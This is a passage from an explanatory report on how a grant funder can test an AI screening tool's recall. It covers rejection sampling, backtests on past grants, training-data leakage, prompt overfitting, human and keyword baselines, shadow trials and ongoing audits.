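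Even if few of a screening tool's rejections are wrong, it can lose most of the good applications. In the literature review *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers. The estimated rate of wrong exclusions was 4.5%, but recall was 98.6% because the researchers had kept so many relevant papers. If 4.5% of the funder's 600 rejections were wrong, it would lose 27 of its 30 good applications. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, make the general point that recall depends on how many relevant documents remain unread, not just on their share of the unread documents.

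The funder should decide what recall it needs before it sees any results. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives 95% as the usual minimum for automated screening in reviews of research literature. Of the 96 reviews it examined that had excluded studies automatically, 57 didn't state their rule for doing so. A funder shouldn't simply copy the 95%, because a missed application could be the best project of the year, whereas one missed study may hardly change the conclusion of a literature review.

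### Reading a sample of the rejections

The obvious test is to have experts read some of the rejected applications. If they read *n* of *N* rejections, and *K* of the *N* are worth funding, the chance that they find none of the *K* is roughly

P(none found) ≈ (1 − n/N)^K.

Suppose the experts read 100 of the 600 applications that the tool rejected and find none worth funding. This would still happen about 5% of the time if the 600 included 16 good applications. The funder can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the tool rejected no more than 16 good applications. If the experts found 27 good applications among the 400 that the tool kept, its recall could be as low as 27 out of 43, or 63%.

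To rule out a loss of four or more, and so show that recall is at least 90%, the experts would have to read 316 rejections and find none worth funding. (This is an exact figure from the hypergeometric distribution, which Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also use.) Even a tool that had lost only three would fail this test 89% of the time, because at least one of the three would turn up in the sample. If one did, the experts would have to read about 450 rejections in total to rule out a loss of four or more, which is three quarters of the reading that the tool should have saved.

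Large funders can check a smaller share of their rejections. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, written for specialists who search documents for lawsuits, explains that the right sample size depends on the number of relevant documents found, the size of the rejected pile and the recall required. If every number in the example were ten times as large, the experts would need to read only about 550 of the 6,000 rejections and, as before, find no good ones among them.

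Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples can make recall look perfect when it is not. In one example, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 that are spread among 100,000 others. Its recall is 25%, but a random sample of 100 unretrieved documents would contain no relevant ones about 5% of the time, making recall appear to be 100%. Webber adds that people who test their own tools have an incentive to keep the sample small, because a small sample is less likely to reveal a mistake.

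*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) relied on a small sample to check a model's high-confidence rejections. It found no relevant papers among the 90 sampled and accepted the other high-confidence rejections unread. Finding none in 90 is compatible with up to about 3.3% of those rejections being relevant. That rate may be acceptable for a literature review, but it is higher than the share of all applications that this funder would support.

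The sample should also include applications that the tool kept. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the rejected applications can overestimate recall. Mixing kept and rejected applications, without labelling which is which, also keeps the experts from deferring to the tool's decisions.

### Running the tool on past grants

A backtest on past grants needs much less reading. The funder has already judged those grants worth funding, so each one tests the tool's recall directly. The funder's experts would have to read about 10,000 new applications, chosen at random, to find 300 worth funding.

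If the tool keeps 285 of 300 past grants, its recall is 95%. The uncertainty comes from the Wilson interval, which works better near 100% than the usual formula based on a bell curve:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.95, *n* is 300 and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 92% to 97%, so the tool would lose between 1 and 2.5 of the 30 good applications in an average round. A funder with 100 past grants, of which the tool keeps 95, gets a wider interval of 89% to 98%.

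Recall isn't enough by itself, because a tool that keeps every application has perfect recall. The funder should also run the tool, with the same cut-off, on, say, 300 unsuccessful applications from the same rounds. To reject 600 out of 1,000 applications in a real round, the tool would need to reject about 185 of these.

But the funder can't use this test set to estimate the tool's precision in the real round. On the test set, the tool would keep 285 grants and about 115 unsuccessful applications, a precision of 71%. In the real round, only 27 of the 400 applications it keeps are worth funding, a precision of 7%. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, in which relevant papers made up 21% of a test sample but 12% of the full collection.

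Funders' guidance supports testing a tool on old applications first. Newman-Griffis and colleagues point out that such tests are easy to run and don't affect new decisions. SMU DataArts advises grantmakers to test tools on historical or fictional applications before using them on live ones.

### Grants that the model already knows

The model may have learned during training which projects won funding. Many public funders publish a summary of every grant, and Qian and colleagues note that language models' training data include public records of funded projects. Rejected applications rarely have a public record. A model could therefore favour past winners because their records were in its training data, and match the funder's decisions less closely on new applications.

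The standard check for whether a model has memorised outcomes is to compare its results on cases from before and after its cutoff, the date when its training data end. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. The study gave five leading models questions about events that all happened after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the earlier events. Models know more about the world near their cutoff, which helps them predict events soon afterwards even when they haven't memorised the answers.

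Even a partial leak can greatly improve a tool's score. Zhang and Stadie score each forecast by its squared error, so leaked information that moves a forecast halfway towards the true outcome removes three quarters of that error. The benefit is largest where the outcome was surprising, which for a funder could mean an unusual project that won against expectations. A leak would then hide the tool's mistakes on the applications it is most likely to misjudge.

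The simplest remedy is to test only on grants awarded after the model's cutoff, with web search turned off. Telling the model to ignore what it knows isn't enough, according to earlier research that Zhang and Stadie cite.

If there are too few recent grants, the funder can add a second model whose training data end before any of the grants. Suppose the tool keeps 97% of the grants from before its cutoff and 90% of the later ones, while the second model keeps 88% and 84%. The estimated leak is

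(97 − 90) − (88 − 84) = 3 percentage points,

so the tool's recall on the older grants is really about 94%. This works only if, without a leak, both models' results would have changed by the same amount between the two periods. When Zhang and Stadie used a much weaker model for comparison, it made the estimated leak larger. A funder would also need many grants to measure a difference as small as three points.

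These corrections don't always reveal a problem. Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage at the cutoff of one leading model, GPT-5.5, but no significant leakage in five others whose results had at first looked suspicious. Their tests could have missed small leaks, but the findings suggest that funders needn't discard every backtest on older grants.

### Other traps in the backtest

A past grant isn't necessarily a good one, so staff should read the 15 grants that the tool rejected. The tool may be better than its 95% recall suggests if most of these projects were disappointing, but that recall wouldn't make up for rejecting the funder's greatest success.

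Staff could also mark the outstanding grants before the test. If there are 20 and the tool keeps them all, the funder can be 95% confident only that it would keep at least 86% of such projects. All the tests should use the applications as first submitted, because the final versions may include improvements that reviewers asked for.

Developers can also make a tool look better than it is by adjusting the prompt until it does well on the test applications. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 30 past grants, and each prompt has a true recall of 90%. If the prompts make unrelated mistakes, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them keeps all 30. The developers would probably choose that prompt and report perfect recall. In practice, similar prompts make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

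Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend testing on data set aside for the purpose. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) illustrates the reason with a different task, checking whether evidence supports a claim. Two sets of prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right, but their results differed by 8 percentage points on 120 cases that had been set aside. A funder with 400 past grants could use 100 to write the prompt and choose the cut-off, and the other 300 only once, for the final test.

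The funder should record every prompt it tries. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) warns that a developer can appear careful by reporting a small search while leaving out earlier rounds. Its measure of overfitting risk rises with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so going from one prompt to ten raises it as much as going from ten to a hundred.

Old applications also differ from new ones because more people now write with AI. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 summaries of funded grants. After ChatGPT's release, these words and phrases became 52% more common at the US National Science Foundation, 27% at the National Institutes of Health and 54% at UKRI. The average length of summaries and sentences hardly changed. The rate has recently fallen at the National Science Foundation and UKRI, but Naser cautions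 that this may be because newer models use fewer of these words.

A tool that did well on applications from 2021 might therefore do worse now, particularly if it relies on polished writing to recognise good work. The most recent rounds make the best test. If the funder has to use older rounds, it can report recall for each year, although leakage of the older grants could also cause a decline.

### Comparing the tool with people and keywords

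To interpret a recall of 95%, the funder needs to know how well people would do on the same task. Two people could read the same 200 files, half of them past grants and half unsuccessful applications. They shouldn't see each other's scores, the tool's output or the original decisions. Files from well-known projects are unsuitable because the readers may remember the outcome.

Each reader scores every file, and the funder sets a cut-off for each reader that rejects the same share of unsuccessful applications as the tool does. If the two readers keep 88 and 84 of the 100 past grants, a tool that keeps 95 outperforms both. If they keep 98 and 99, the tool is rejecting several grants that a human reader would have kept.

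The funder should also measure how far the readers agree. The raw percentage is misleading in an ordinary round, because two people who each picked 30 of 1,000 applications at random would agree on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the two readers keep 64% and 62% of the files in the mixed set of 200, and agree on 75% of them. Chance alone would give 53% agreement, so kappa is about 0.46. A kappa near zero would mean that the readers share no clear standard. Noise in reviewers' judgements limits how well any tool can match them, as the UK results showed.

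*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares two human workflows with seven model runs on the same records. For each, it measures how many of 316 confirmed relevant records were kept and how much reading remained. Using both measures prevents a cautious screener from seeming better just because it kept more records.

A funder should also compare the language model with a cheaper method, such as a keyword search, and set both to reject the same number of applications. The model won't necessarily do better. In the Indian study by Nagarajappa and colleagues, a keyword search beat a language model.

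If the tool keeps 285 past grants and a keyword search keeps 270, the funder can compare the two methods by looking at the grants on which they disagree. Suppose the tool alone keeps 20 of these and the keyword search alone keeps 5. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 250 tests. This test is more sensitive than comparing two separate percentages because it leaves out the 275 grants on which the methods agree.

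A funder also needs to know whether the tool gives consistent results. EPPI Centre's *Evaluating new LLM-based tools*, a guide for people who review research literature, includes questions about whether results are the same each time and whether minor changes in the input greatly alter the output. The funder can run the tool several times on the same files and have a person review any application whose verdict changes.

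### A trial run that affects no decisions

The next step is to run the tool during a real round while experts review all 1,000 applications as usual. The "la Caixa" Foundation did this in 2022. The Research on Research Institute calls such a parallel run a "shadow experiment". Its *AFIRE* describes one that the institute is setting up with several funders to test desk rejection by staff, and to measure how accurately staff can predict which applications external reviewers will reject.

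Leakage isn't a problem in a trial run, because nobody knows the outcomes yet, but the funder must make its decisions before seeing the tool's verdicts. Stanford Impact Labs ran its tool in parallel after a backtest, but revealed the AI reports before it had made its decisions.

*Funder experimentation with AI* (Stafford, 2026) describes a trial at a research conference in London, where the organisers tested software for matching reviewers with 441 submissions. They asked submitters and reviewers for consent, kept all the data on their own computers and analysed it only after settling the programme. Stafford expects funders to announce the main measure and the analysis before an experiment and to publish the result whatever it is.

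One round gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the tool keeps 27 of the 30 applications that the experts fund, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 74% to 97%. For a more precise estimate, the funder can combine several rounds, or also measure recall for shortlisted applications, since there are more of them. A single trial is mainly useful for checking that the tool doesn't do much worse on new applications than it did in the backtest.

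Newman-Griffis and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some applications go through ordinary screening and others through AI screening with human oversight. This would be a good way to measure the time saved, but it would be unlikely to show whether AI screening wrongly rejects applications worth funding. With 500 applications in each group, the funder would expect 15 worth funding in each. If AI screening wrongly rejected 10% of them, the difference would be one or two applications, too small to distinguish from chance.

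### Checks after the tool goes into use

Once the funder starts rejecting applications on the tool's advice alone, it no longer learns how reviewers would have judged them. It can check by sending a random sample of these applications to full review, without telling reviewers which ones the tool rejected. If it sends 10% of the 600 rejections, reviewers get 60 extra applications, and the funder still avoids 540 reviews.

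The results take several rounds to become useful. If the tool rejects 3 good applications in a round, a 10% sample of rejections will usually contain none of them. After five rounds, reviewers will have read 300 of 3,000 rejections. If they have found nothing worth funding, the funder can be 95% confident that the tool rejected no more than 28 good applications. If there were about 150 good applications in total, its recall would be at least 81%. This is a weaker result than the backtest gives, but it comes from current applications and doesn't depend on the funder's old decisions.

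A funder can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling doubtful cases more heavily. Suppose 100 of the 600 rejections were close to the cut-off. The funder could send 40 of those and 20 of the other 500 to reviewers. Each good application found in the first group would then count as 2.5, because reviewers read two in five, and each one found in the second would count as 25, because they read one in 25. These weights are valid only if the funder chooses at random within each group.

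The funder should also check recall separately for different fields and groups of applicants. Suppose 60 of the 300 past grants went to researchers at small universities, and the tool keeps 54 of these (90%) but 231 of the other 240 (96%). If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The funder should still read the six rejected grants and test more applications from small universities. But if it checks 20 unrelated groups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the 5% level even if the tool is fair.

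A screening tool needs a new test whenever its model changes. A provider can update or withdraw a commercial model, while an open-weight model stays the same as long as the funder keeps the files. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend recording each version so that people can still interpret past decisions. They also recommend that staff regularly judge a sample of cases without AI and compare the results. A new application form, a different call or a surge in applications can make an old test irrelevant even if the model hasn't changed.

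Rerunning the test on the same 300 grants is cheap, but the results become less useful each time. The funder may start choosing models and prompts that happen to do well on those particular grants, and a newer model's training data are more likely to include them. The funder should therefore replace some of the oldest grants with new ones every year, and keep the newest grants out of all testing until it has chosen the model and prompt.
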